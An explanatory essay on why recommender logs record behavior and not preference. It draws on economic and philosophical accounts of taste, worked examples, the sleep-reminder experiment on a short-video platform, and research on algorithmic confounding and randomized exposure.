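# Telling preference change apart from behavior change in recommender data

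## What a recommender log records about a user

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items a user sees, such as videos on TikTok, posts on LinkedIn or films on the Netflix home page. Most do this by predicting what the user will do with each item. They base these predictions on a log, which records what the system showed each user and how the user responded.

Researchers want to know whether recommenders change what users like or only what users do. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that any recommender will influence its users' preferences to some extent, but says that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence occurs in practice. One obstacle is that the log records only behavior. Viewing of something may increase because the user has come to value it more,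 which is a change in preference. It may also increase because the feed offers more of it, the user has learned that it is better than they thought, or someone else is using the phone.

### How a feed comes about

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. When a user opens the app or swipes, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores each one for that user, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. The score depends on the user, the video and the context, which includes location, season and time of day. The system represents the user as an embedding, a long list of numbers computed from the person's past recorded actions, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

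The score itself is usually a weighted sum of predicted actions. X (2026), in the description it published with its feed code, lists fifteen of them, including liking a post, replying, lingering on it, following its author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A model estimates the probability of each action, and the formula is

score = sum over all actions of (weight × probability of the action)

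Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. With made-up weights of 1 for a like and −20 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block would score 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the user would probably never see it. Luo and colleagues note that the platform sets the weights to suit its business goals. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's ranker, whose targets include "long dwell" (staying on a post past a set time), likes, comments and shares.

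Recommenders then apply rules that may have little to do with the user. TikTok replaces a high-scoring video if it is too similar to others in the feed, for instance because they use the same sound. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. A person can therefore see fewer cooking videos on Tuesday than on Monday even if nothing they did gave the system a reason to show fewer.

TikTok's score estimates how likely a user is to act in certain ways. TikTok describes a higher score as a closer match to the user's preferences, but the score is a good guide to preferences only to the extent that the user's actions reflect what they value.

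The system then trains on the user's actions. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily, and that their newer model takes as input up to 1,000 of a member's recent impressions (single showings of a post), each paired with what the member did. A change in a member's behavior can therefore soon change what the system shows.

### What the log keeps

Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released *VK-LSVD*, a real log from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. It has 40.8 billion rows from 10 million users over six months, and each row is one video shown to one user. The row gives anonymous ID numbers for the user and the video, the place where the video appeared (feed or search, for example), the operating system and app, and the seconds watched. It also records whether the user liked, disliked, shared or bookmarked the video, visited the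 author's profile, or opened the comments. The rows are in chronological order. A separate file gives each user's age, gender and most frequent location, but no field records what the user wanted.

Users rarely say whether they like what they are shown. The VK log has 1.17 billion likes, about 3 for every 100 videos shown, and 11.9 million dislikes, about 3 for every 10,000. For most of the other rows, researchers have to infer the user's opinion from watch time.

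Exposure is the set of items the system showed the user. The response is what the user did with them, and the response rate is the share of shown items that the user took up. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical feed shows about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, which is a response rate of 30%. A longer cutoff would give a lower rate for the same behavior.

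The signals that show whether a user chose an item also depend on the screen layout. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) records twelve kinds of feedback from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. In one layout, users choose from two columns of thumbnails and have to click to watch, so the click is the key signal. In another, videos start automatically and view time becomes an important signal, though a short view may only mean that the user has not left yet.

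Exposure is also hard to measure. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined six months of logs from a mobile news app. Park could compare 11,440 clicks with a recommendation list for the same user on the same day, and only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on the list. Readers mostly came by other routes, mainly headline modules, which accounted for 65.4% of the clicks Park could classify. An article's presence on the list also didn't prove that the reader had seen it. This gap should be smaller on a full-screen video feed because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the user at least briefly considers every video that comes up.

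Items that never reached the screen often leave no usable record. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), a paper on the feed of the shopping app Taobao, describes how industrial systems retrieve and score items, leave out those that rank too low to fit, and discard their records on an enormous scale. Even complete records would lack the user's response to these items. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by inserting randomly chosen videos into people's feeds 1.19 million times over two weeks, so that exposure to those videos did not depend on the system's guess about the user.

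### The choice behind each row

Carroll and colleagues treat each choice as a matter of probability, which depends on the list of items on offer and on the user's preferences at that moment. With the setting written in as well, the idea is

P(user takes up item j) = P(j | S, c, z)

Here the vertical bar means "given", S is the set of items shown, c is the setting, and z is the user's internal state. The internal state is everything in the user that affects the choice: tastes, beliefs about the items, habits, mood, and satiation, which is a temporary drop in how much the user values something after having a lot of it.

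The log contains all or most of S. It contains parts of c, such as the device and the time, but not whether the user is on a train or has a child on their lap. It never contains z. Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users partly because real interaction data don't include the true preferences needed to check an estimate.

The log does contain some traces of the user's state. Hertel and colleagues found that when a LinkedIn member stays more than 15 seconds on the first post of a session, long stays become more likely on the later posts of that session than on posts outside it. The member may have had time to spare or been in a mood to read, or the posts may have been good that day, and we can't tell which from the actions alone.

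Economists often give the probability a definite shape. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, model what a Netflix user watches on a given day. Each title j has a value v<sub>j</sub> for the user, made up of the match between the title and the user's tastes plus a bonus if the title is among the recommendations. A random term covers everything else, and under a standard assumption about that term the chance of watching title j is

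P(j) = exp(v<sub>j</sub>) / (1 + Σ exp(v<sub>k</sub>))

where the sum runs over all the titles in the catalog and the 1 stands for the outside option, watching nothing on Netflix that day.

Netflix recommends titles it expects the user to like, so a strong taste for a title and a recommendation of it tend to occur together. A viewing record alone does not show which one led to the viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues used the random exploration that Netflix builds into its recommendations to separate the two effects. But their taste term summarizes what the user watched before, and they were not mainly asking whether that viewing had changed the user or the tastes had been there all along.

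### One user, six explanations

Take an invented user of a short-video app, who used to watch 6 cooking videos a day and now watches 24. The log shows this:

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos served | 30 | 60 |
| Share of them watched | 20% | 40% |
| Cooking videos watched | 6 | 24 |

Exposure doubled and so did the response rate, which is why the count went up fourfold. It would be natural to conclude that the user has come to love cooking. The log is consistent with that, but also with a good deal else:

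- The feed changed: the system served more cooking videos, or picked ones better suited to this user, who responded as they always would have.
- The user learned that cooking videos, or one particular cook, are better than they had assumed, while valuing the same things as before.
- The user formed a habit, so that past watching now raises the chance of watching again.
- The user grew tired of something else, say football clips, and cooking fills the gap until the appetite for football comes back.
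- The setting changed: the user now scrolls while making dinner, or shares the phone with a partner who cooks.
- The user's taste changed, and they value this kind of video more than they used to, even with full knowledge of it.

Several of these can be true at once, and one can cause another. The feed changed, since the system served twice as many cooking videos, but it may have changed because the user had already started watching more of them.

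In the formula above, suppose that all the cooking videos are alike and that the user either watches or skips each one, so that P = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)). If the response rate rises from 20% to 40%, v rises from −1.39 to −0.41, an increase of 0.98. A stronger taste for cooking could cause that increase, but so could a better opinion of the videos, a habit, or being tired of football. If the videos are not all alike, better selection by the system could also cause it.

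Manipulation is influence by improper means, such as deception or exploiting a weakness. It is not listed above as a separate explanation because it can work through several of the listed changes. For instance, misleading thumbnails would act on the user's beliefs, and a feed tuned to keep a tired person scrolling might work through habit.

### Why the cause matters

A designer has to decide what to recommend next. If the user was only tired of football for two weeks, a system that treats the 24 cooking videos as evidence of a lasting preference will show less football just as the user wants it again. The mistake may also be slow to appear in the log, because a user who is shown few football clips has few chances to watch one.

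A researcher who counts the jump from 6 to 24 as a change of taste may report that the recommender changed a preference when it only changed what was in the feed. More data of the same kind will not necessarily fix this error. EU rules let approved researchers ask large platforms for users' content exposure and engagement history, according to a law firm's summary, VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025). That data would include both rows of the cooking example, served and watched, but not the user's internal state.

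The right remedy for a regulator depends on why people watch. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive design. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. In November it added a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect", which Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes as the repeated recommendation of similar content based on users' earlier interactions. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that when a user repeatedly watches videos on a topic such as weight loss, the system "interprets these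 interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. TikTok disputes both sets of findings. If people watch such videos mainly because the feed keeps supplying them, changing the recommender should reduce the viewing. If they watch mainly out of habit, screen-time breaks or an end to infinite scroll are more likely to work, and changing only the ranking formula might have little effect.

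## What it means for a preference to change

A change of taste was one of six explanations for why the user went from 6 cooking videos a day to 24. Whether it is the right one depends on what a preference is, and economists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. Some would say the user's preferences changed under most of the six explanations, and others would say they didn't change under any of them.

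### Choices, judgments and answers

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to describe consumers by their choices alone, without the concept of "utility" (Wong 2006, *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*). Economists call this approach revealed preference. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. To be consistent, someone who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X from another set containing both.

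On this view a preference is a pattern of choice, so a lasting change in what someone picks from the same options is a change of preference. In the cooking example, the larger supply of videos would not count as a change of preference. The higher response rate would count if the videos were all alike, whether the cause was learning, habit or boredom with football.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house when the choice is between tea and going home, but leaves when the friend offers tea or cocaine. These choices break the consistency rule, but it would be odd to conclude that the visitor no longer likes tea. Presumably they learned something about the friend from the offer. Cases like this suggest that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the person believes. People also have preferences about things they never get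 to choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) concludes that preferences are states of mind. He rejects definitions based on choice and on expected advantage, and calls preferences "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank one option against another, subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them, and total because they take in everything the person thinks relevant, including moral scruples. A viewer who loves horror films but skips one because a child is in the room prefers, in this sense, to skip it. A preference changes when the overall ranking changes, even if the person never gets a chance to act on it.

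In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) replies that economists don't need an explicit definition of this kind, though he regards Hausman's account as a useful model of their theory.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a different doubt, about whether people have a ranking at all before someone asks for it. In their best-known experiments, from the early 1970s, people compared a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher selling price on the riskier one. They seem to have worked out their answers when asked, and choosing and pricing led them to different rankings. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly held that we assign weights to our reasons as we decide, rather than discovering weights that were already there.

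If preferences are constructed in this way, two measurements can differ simply because the questions differed. A researcher looking for change would have to ask the same question in the same way both times. Even then, a different answer might just reflect something that came to mind that day.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference, for AI systems such as recommenders, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. They include habits among the automatic processes, so a new habit can be a new preference. That breadth suits their aim of bringing several disciplines together to study preference change. It is less useful for explaining the extra cooking videos, because it doesn't separate habit from taste. Samuelson's and Hausman's accounts have a similar drawback, since on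 either account a person who merely learns something about a video can count as having changed preferences.

### Tastes and derived preferences

A taste is how much a person values a kind of experience, given full knowledge of it. A derived preference is a ranking of particular items that follows from the person's tastes and their beliefs about those items.

Take an invented viewer who values a good thriller at 10, a good comedy at 6, and a bad film of either kind at 0. She is choosing between a thriller that she thinks has an 80% chance of being good and a comedy that she thinks has a 90% chance. The expected values are

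thriller: 0.8 × 10 = 8

comedy: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

so she ranks the thriller first. Then a friend whose judgment she trusts tells her that the thriller gives away its twist in the opening scene. She lowers its chance of being good to 30%, which brings its value down to 3, and now she ranks the comedy first. Her derived preference has reversed, but she values good thrillers and good comedies exactly as she did before. If the friend turns out to have been talking about another film, her old ranking will come back.

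A change of taste could produce the same reversal. Suppose she hears nothing about the film but comes to value good thrillers at only 5. The thriller is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, and she again chooses the comedy. Someone who saw only her choice between these two films could not tell which change had happened. Her other choices might help, because a weaker taste for thrillers should lower her ranking of all thrillers, while news about one film should affect mainly that film.

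Information can also change a taste directly. Someone who hears that a friend has died in a car crash may stop enjoying films with car chases, even though their beliefs about what the films contain haven't changed. We therefore can't conclude that a person's tastes stayed the same just because they learned something before their behavior changed.

### The case for tastes that never change

George Stigler and Gary Becker, two economists at the University of Chicago, argued that economists can do without changes of taste altogether. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that people's tastes are stable over time and similar from person to person, and that this is enough to explain widespread or persistent behavior. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

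1. What people ultimately want is not the goods they buy. They want things such as music appreciation, health or social distinction, which they produce for themselves out of goods, time, skill and knowledge.
2. How much they want these things does not change.
3. Each of these things has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the person to produce a little more of it. The price depends on the person's skill and knowledge as well as on what the goods cost and what an hour of their time is worth.
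4. Experience and information change skill and knowledge, and so change shadow prices.
5. People do the best they can with their time and money, so they tend to produce more of what has become cheaper for them.

It follows that behavior can change a great deal while tastes stay fixed.

Their main example answers a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker say that the taste stays the same and that the listener gets better at listening. Past listening builds up a stock of "music capital", and the more of it a person has, the more appreciation they get from each hour. The shadow price of appreciation is

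price = w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save in future.

Leaving A aside, suppose that an hour of a listener's time is worth $20. As a beginner, she gets one unit of music appreciation per hour, so each unit costs her $20 worth of time. After a year of practice she gets two units per hour, and the price falls to $10. If she used to enjoy 5 units a week, she spent 5 hours on music. At the lower price she might want 12 units, which take 6 hours, or only 8, which take 4. Her appreciation rises in both cases, but her listening time rises only if the lower price more than doubles the number of units she wants. A music service that logs hours could therefore record a drop in her listening even though she was getting more out of music.

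They explain advertising similarly. An advertisement leads people to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product will give them more of something they already wanted. On this account, even a false advertisement does not change tastes, so stable tastes would not show that an influence was harmless.

One worry is that the argument can explain any behavior. An economist can say that a user's cooking-video capital has grown if the user watches more cooking videos and shrunk if the user watches fewer, and nobody can observe this capital directly to check. A theory that fits any behavior gives us no reason to believe that tastes are stable.

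Stigler and Becker make the same complaint about their opponents. They say changes of taste offer "endless degrees of freedom", because anyone can invoke one when other explanations fail. Explanations based on prices must obey the rule that people want less of something as it gets more expensive. They admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its predictions are. For example, they distinguish beneficial addictions such as music, where past use makes the experience cheaper to produce, from harmful ones such as heroin, where past use makes it more expensive. They predict that a tax will reduce addicts' use a lot for beneficial addictions and only a little for harmful ones.

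This reply shows that a particular model with stable tastes can fail. If a tax on heroin sharply cut addicts' use of it, that would count against the model's account of heroin. It would not refute the general thesis that tastes are stable, because an economist could always look for another hidden good that addicts wanted. A successful prediction also does not show that tastes stayed fixed, since a model in which they change may predict the same thing.

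There is also evidence that preferences themselves change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sexual behavior varies with hormones, eating varies with blood sugar, and many habits change with age. It would be strained to describe all of this as people getting better or worse at producing things they had always wanted to the same degree. Most people also remember wanting different things as children, and would not say they had merely been misinformed.

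Part of the disagreement is about what a taste is a taste for. Stigler and Becker accept that an extra hour of music becomes worth more to a listener with practice, but they call her taste unchanged because they mean her taste for appreciation. Most people would say she had acquired a stronger taste for music. Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling Change in Individual Characteristics*, takes this everyday view and lists the taste for Mozart among the characteristics that experience changes. Franklin and colleagues likewise hold that people come to prefer activities that are easier for them, so they would describe a gain in skill as a cause of preference change, while Stigler and Becker treat it as an alternative explanation.

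### When different properties come to matter

Sometimes a person's preferences seem to change without any new information or skill. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, imagine someone who used to care whether food tasted rich, and who after suffering from gallstones cares only whether it is healthy. In their model every option has many properties, but only some of them are "motivationally salient", meaning that the person takes them into account when forming a preference. Call the set of salient properties M. The person also has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call the weighing relation. Then

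the person prefers x to y in state M if {properties in M that x has} ranks above {properties in M that y has}

Their worked example uses cakes that are sweet or not and healthy or not. The weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, the person prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness is salient, the preference reverses because the healthy cake's advantage is no longer considered. The person knows both cakes' properties throughout. Something similar might happen on a streaming service if rows labeled "award winners" and "easy watching" brought different properties of the same films to mind.

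Dietrich and List don't think every such reversal can be described as learning. Learning rules out possibilities, so it does not easily explain someone who switches back and forth as the setting changes. It also doesn't account for people who guard against their own future preferences. For example, a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects that the temptations of wine would become salient inside and he would want to drink.

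Their model could also be criticized for fitting any observation, and they respond by showing what evidence would count against it. For instance, if at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 levels of preference. Someone who reliably distinguished nine levels would refute that version of the model.

Whether a shift in salience is a change of taste depends on how one interprets the weighing relation. Dietrich and List first present it as underlying preferences, so the preference between the cakes does change. They then offer a second reading, in which the weighing relation is itself a stable preference over options as the person perceives them, and only the perception changes. They suggest that psychologists may have to decide between the two readings.

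For recommender data, it seems to matter how many settings the shift covers. If the man in the bar wants wine only while he is inside, it would be strange to say that his tastes change each time he walks through the door. The person with gallstones has stopped caring about richness in every setting, which is much closer to a change of taste. The clearest case would be someone who considers both sweetness and health and comes to rank sweetness higher. That would change the weighing relation itself, which Dietrich and List hold fixed, so their model does not explain how it could happen.

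### Olives, heroin and jazz

Suppose someone hates olives at 20, tries them a dozen times over the years, and loves them at 30. Under Samuelson's approach, the preference has changed because the person now picks olives and used to leave them. Stigler and Becker could say that the person always valued something that olives provide and has learned to get it from them. In Dietrich and List's terms, bitterness may have stopped being salient to the person.

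Whether the person's taste changed depends on what "full knowledge" includes. At 20 the person had eaten olives and knew how they tasted, but did not know how much they would enjoy olives ten years later. If full knowledge had to include that, every acquired taste would be a discovery about oneself, and tastes could hardly ever change. It makes more sense to require knowledge only of the item and of what it is like for the person at the time. The love of olives is then a real change of taste. It would have been learning if the person had eaten only bad olives at 20 and later tried good ones.

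A heroin user may take the drug every day and wish not to want it. Judged by choices, this person prefers heroin. Stigler and Becker would say that the user has a stable taste for euphoria, but past use has made euphoria harder to produce, so the user now takes more heroin and gets less euphoria. They suggest that a treatment which reduced this effect would leave the user better off. That explains why someone might wish the drug worked better, but this user wishes to be free of the desire. Philosophers call such a wish a second-order preference or meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

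Full knowledge doesn't help here, because a heroin user may know exactly what the drug is like. The difficulty is in the word "values". The user feels a strong pull toward heroin, may enjoy it less than at first, and disapproves of taking it. If valuing something meant being drawn to it, the user's taste for heroin would have grown with use, and taste would be hard to tell apart from habit. It is more useful to separate the pull from the worth the person finds in the experience. Under that distinction, a person can use more heroin even though their taste for it has stayed the same or weakened.

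The third case is a listener who once heard jazz as a jumble and now follows the harmony and notices when a soloist reworks the tune. She has always known how the records sound to her, but the same records now give her a different experience. If she had always loved following the structure of a Bach fugue, it would be natural to side with Stigler and Becker and say that jazz has become a new way of satisfying an old taste, but if she had never cared for structure in any music, it looks more as though lessons or listening gave her a new one.

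Her case is harder than the olive case because the answer depends on how we describe the experience. If we describe it as "listening to jazz", she values it more than she used to, so her taste has changed, but if we describe it as "hearing structure in music", she may have valued it all along. The olive case could raise the same problem if olives no longer tasted bitter to the person at 30. With specific enough descriptions, we could describe almost any change of taste as a change in what the person experiences.

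### A working definition

Here, a change in preference means a change in taste. A person's taste has changed if, given full knowledge of the items and of what they are like for that person at the time, the person values a kind of experience more or less than before. If a ranking changes only because the person's beliefs have changed, that is a change in a derived preference. In principle, one could test for a change in taste by asking the person to compare the same items on two occasions. The person would need to be fully informed both times, in the same setting, and not have just had their fill of either item. If the rankings differed, and habit was not the reason, a taste would have changed.

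This definition does not settle the case of the jazz listener. Researchers who study music or other things that take practice need to state whether they count a gain in skill as a change of taste, because the same data could support either answer. The definition also leaves open whether valuing an experience means enjoying it or judging it worthwhile. A viewer may enjoy an hour of short videos and still think it was wasted. Finally, the definition does not set how long a change has to last. A dislike of football clips that is gone in two weeks is probably satiation, but no exact number of weeks separates satiation from a change of taste.

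## Changes in the feed rather than in the user

A recommender can change what people watch just by changing what it serves, so the user who went from 6 cooking videos a day to 24 may value cooking videos exactly as much as before. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised users' engagement. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have had similar tastes at the start, and the difference must have begun with the feed. The feed may then have changed the users as well, since their political opinions also shifted.

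An algorithmic feed can also keep affecting behavior after it is turned off. The University of St.Gallen reports that users in this experiment kept following accounts they had found through the algorithmic feed, even after the algorithm was turned off. Posts from those accounts could appear in their chronological feeds, so their behavior could stay different even if their tastes had not changed.

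### Exposure and response

For any one user on any one day,

played = recommended × response rate

In the cooking example, the daily count rose from 6 videos (30 × 20%) to 24 (60 × 40%). Doubling the exposure alone would have added 6 videos a day, and so would doubling the response rate alone. The other 6 of the 18 extra videos appear only because both doubled.

The system is not necessarily responsible for a change in exposure, nor the user for a change in response. Exposure depends partly on the user, because the app keeps serving videos for as long as the person keeps swiping. If cooking makes up 10% of the feed, someone who scrolls through 300 videos a day gets 30 cooking videos, and if they spend twice as long on the app during a holiday, they get 60. It therefore helps to split exposure into the total number of videos served and the category's share of them.

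The response rate depends partly on the system. Suppose that this user has always watched 60% of the baking videos that came up and 10% of the grilling videos, and that the system adds 30 baking videos a day:

| | Served before | Served after | Share watched | Watched before | Watched after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 6 | 36 | 60% | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Grilling | 24 | 24 | 10% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
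| All cooking | 30 | 60 | 20%, then 40% | 6 | 24 |

The response rate for cooking doubles, and the whole fourfold rise comes from the feed. A researcher whose log labeled all these videos "cooking" would see only the bottom row.

The split also needs a complete record of what users were shown. On the news app that Park studied, most clicked articles were not on the recommendation list, so dividing clicks by listed articles would not give a meaningful response rate.

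### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which the Chinese short-video platform tried to get people to use it less at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small constant to the score of every reminder clip. A clip still had to outscore other videos to be shown, and the boost ended once a user had been shown one reminder. The campaign therefore changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical daily feed.

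The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Luo and colleagues analyzed 200,000 users who were active on the first day, half of them from the treatment group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher.

These figures cover everyone in the treatment group, but only 18.5% of them received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the campaign affected people only through the reminders, its effect on those who received one because of it must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one short clip asking them to go to bed.

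The effect also outlasted the campaign. In a week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8% higher during the campaign, 6.9% higher a week later and still 3.6% higher in week 8. Total use stayed a little under 1% higher through week 6, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant. Users who never opened the app late at night during the campaign showed no effect, as expected. The reminders may have worked as intended on some people. Among users who had not been on the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was slightly lower in the treatment group, but this could be chance.

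Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had learned from people's responses. On their account, the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence of its mistake. The reminders prompted new responses, and the system used them to adjust the feed after the campaign ended.

They set this out in a small model. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and m the system's estimate of θ. After new data arrive, the estimate becomes

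new m = (1 − ω) × old m + ω × θ

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the data are more informative. The system changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold, which represents the cost of retraining and similar obstacles. Say that θ is 0.6, the old estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. If ordinary viewing has an ω of 0.2, the estimate moves only to 0.28 and the feed stays as it was. If responses to the campaign raise ω to 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.4 and the system starts serving twice as much celebrity content. The user then watches more, because the feed suits them better. Since θ is 0.6 throughout, the model produces a lasting rise in viewing with no change in taste.

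### Testing whether the recommender had learned

The reminders might instead have changed the users. For instance, they may have advertised celebrities and made people keener on celebrity content and anything like it. Luo and colleagues tested this by examining exposure and response separately in 38 video categories. They measured how closely each category was related to celebrity entertainment by how often, before the experiment, it had appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content.

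In the eight weeks after the campaign, the more closely a category was related to celebrity content, the more its share of treated users' recommendations rose. A pattern this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The share for gaming videos was 3.9% higher for treated users and the share for anime was 2.5% higher, while the share for books was 2.4% lower. Response rates also rose in almost every category, but the rise had no clear connection with relatedness. If the clips had worked as advertisements, response rates should have risen most for celebrity-like content.

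The reminders might also have made people fonder of the platform as a whole. Luo and colleagues think this is unlikely because the time people spent on live streams, which the boosted feed does not include, did not change during the campaign or in the eight weeks after it.

During the campaign, treated users were served 7.3% more gaming videos and watched 10% more. By the identity, the group's overall response rate rose by about 2.5% (1.10 / 1.073), so most of the extra viewing came from greater exposure. Some of the extra exposure came from people spending longer on the app, since gaming's share of the feed rose by only 3.9%. The average of individual users' response rates rose by only 1.3%, less than the group's rate, because it counts a light user's day as much as a heavy user's. The identity is exact for one user's day or for a group's totals, but not for averages of individual rates.

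The tests make it hard to explain the results by advertising alone, but I would not call the learning explanation established. With only 38 categories, the tests could easily miss a weak link between relatedness and response rates. If the system had learned that people wanted celebrities, it is also odd that celebrity entertainment's own share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming's. The feed depends on the time of day, so its mix could also have shifted because people were using the app more at night. Comparing feeds from the same hour would help check this.

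The live-stream result suggests that people did not come to like everything on the platform more, but they could have come to like short videos more. Eight weeks of extra late-night use could also reflect a habit, although Luo and colleagues argue that people acting out of habit would repeat their old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed.

They also expected the campaign to have the largest effect on users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

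The general rise in response rates is the hardest result to interpret. Luo and colleagues attribute it to better selection within categories, as when the system in the cooking example found more of the baking videos that the user had always liked. But response rates would also rise in every category if users had come to like short videos more in general. Category totals cannot distinguish these explanations, because the videos within each category may have changed. To tell whether the users changed, a researcher would need their responses to videos that the system had not chosen for them.

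### Algorithmic confounding

Confounding occurs when one thing influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, give the example of champagne drinkers, who may live longer because they tend to be richer, not because of the champagne. In recommender data, a user's preferences influence both what the user does next and, through the user's past actions, what the system recommends. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, called this algorithmic confounding.

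Imagine a platform where half the users are cooking fans, who watch 50% of the cooking videos they get, and the other half watch 10%. If the system hands out cooking videos at random, users watch 30% of them overall. If it gets better at finding the fans and sends them 90 of every 100 cooking videos, that rate rises to 46% (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%). No user has become more likely to watch a given cooking video, though someone reading the log might think that cooking had become more popular.

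Chaney and colleagues used simulated users to show that the problem can also make tastes appear to converge. Each of 100 users had fixed preferences and chose items based partly on those preferences and partly on how high the system ranked them. For pairs of similar users, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had. They compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which were based on the users' true preferences.

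When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users' behavior became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, and then the difference faded. When they repeatedly retrained the recommenders on behavior already influenced by earlier recommendations, users' behavior became more alike than their preferences warranted, without a matching gain in satisfaction. This happened with every recommender they tried except the random one. Anyone who treated behavior as a direct record of taste would have concluded that users' tastes were converging, although the simulation held them fixed.

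*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic simulation based on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. When users accepted recommendations at a constant rate, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time under every recommender tested. But these users' independent choices also depended on what they had consumed before, so the feed may not have been the only cause of the narrowing. Both simulations show that behavior can drift without a change in underlying taste, but not how much of the drift on a real platform happens this way.

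A platform can in principle avoid confounding, because it knows everything that went into each recommendation. Merkov and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo describe how ordinary engineering can introduce it anyway. Suppose a recommender uses each user's age and country on Day 2. To save effort, the team drops country from the next version and trains it on Day 2's clicks using age alone. Country had influenced both what people saw and what they clicked, so the new model misjudges which items suit which users. In their simulation of this kind of mistake, the click rate fell on Day 3 and recovered on Day 4, although the users had not changed.

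### Why random exposure helps

Choosing videos at random removes the confounding, because the user's preferences cannot influence the choice. In the cooking example, the platform could also have inserted some cooking videos drawn at random from a fixed pool, half baking and half grilling. The user would have watched about 35% of these both before and after the change, so a researcher could have seen that the response rate in the ordinary feed doubled because of better selection.

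In rough outline, Gao and colleagues drew the random videos in KuaiRand, the Kuaishou dataset, from a pool of 7,583 videos, after removing advertisements and other spam. Each time the system prepared a list for one of the chosen users, it had a fixed chance of replacing one of the recommendations with a random video. Users did not know about the replacements.

The dataset covers 27,285 users, who saw an average of about 43 random videos each. That is enough to estimate how large groups respond to a category, but one person might see only a handful of random cooking videos in two weeks, so it would be hard to tell whether that person had changed. Gao and colleagues also left out anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, so heavier users are probably overrepresented.

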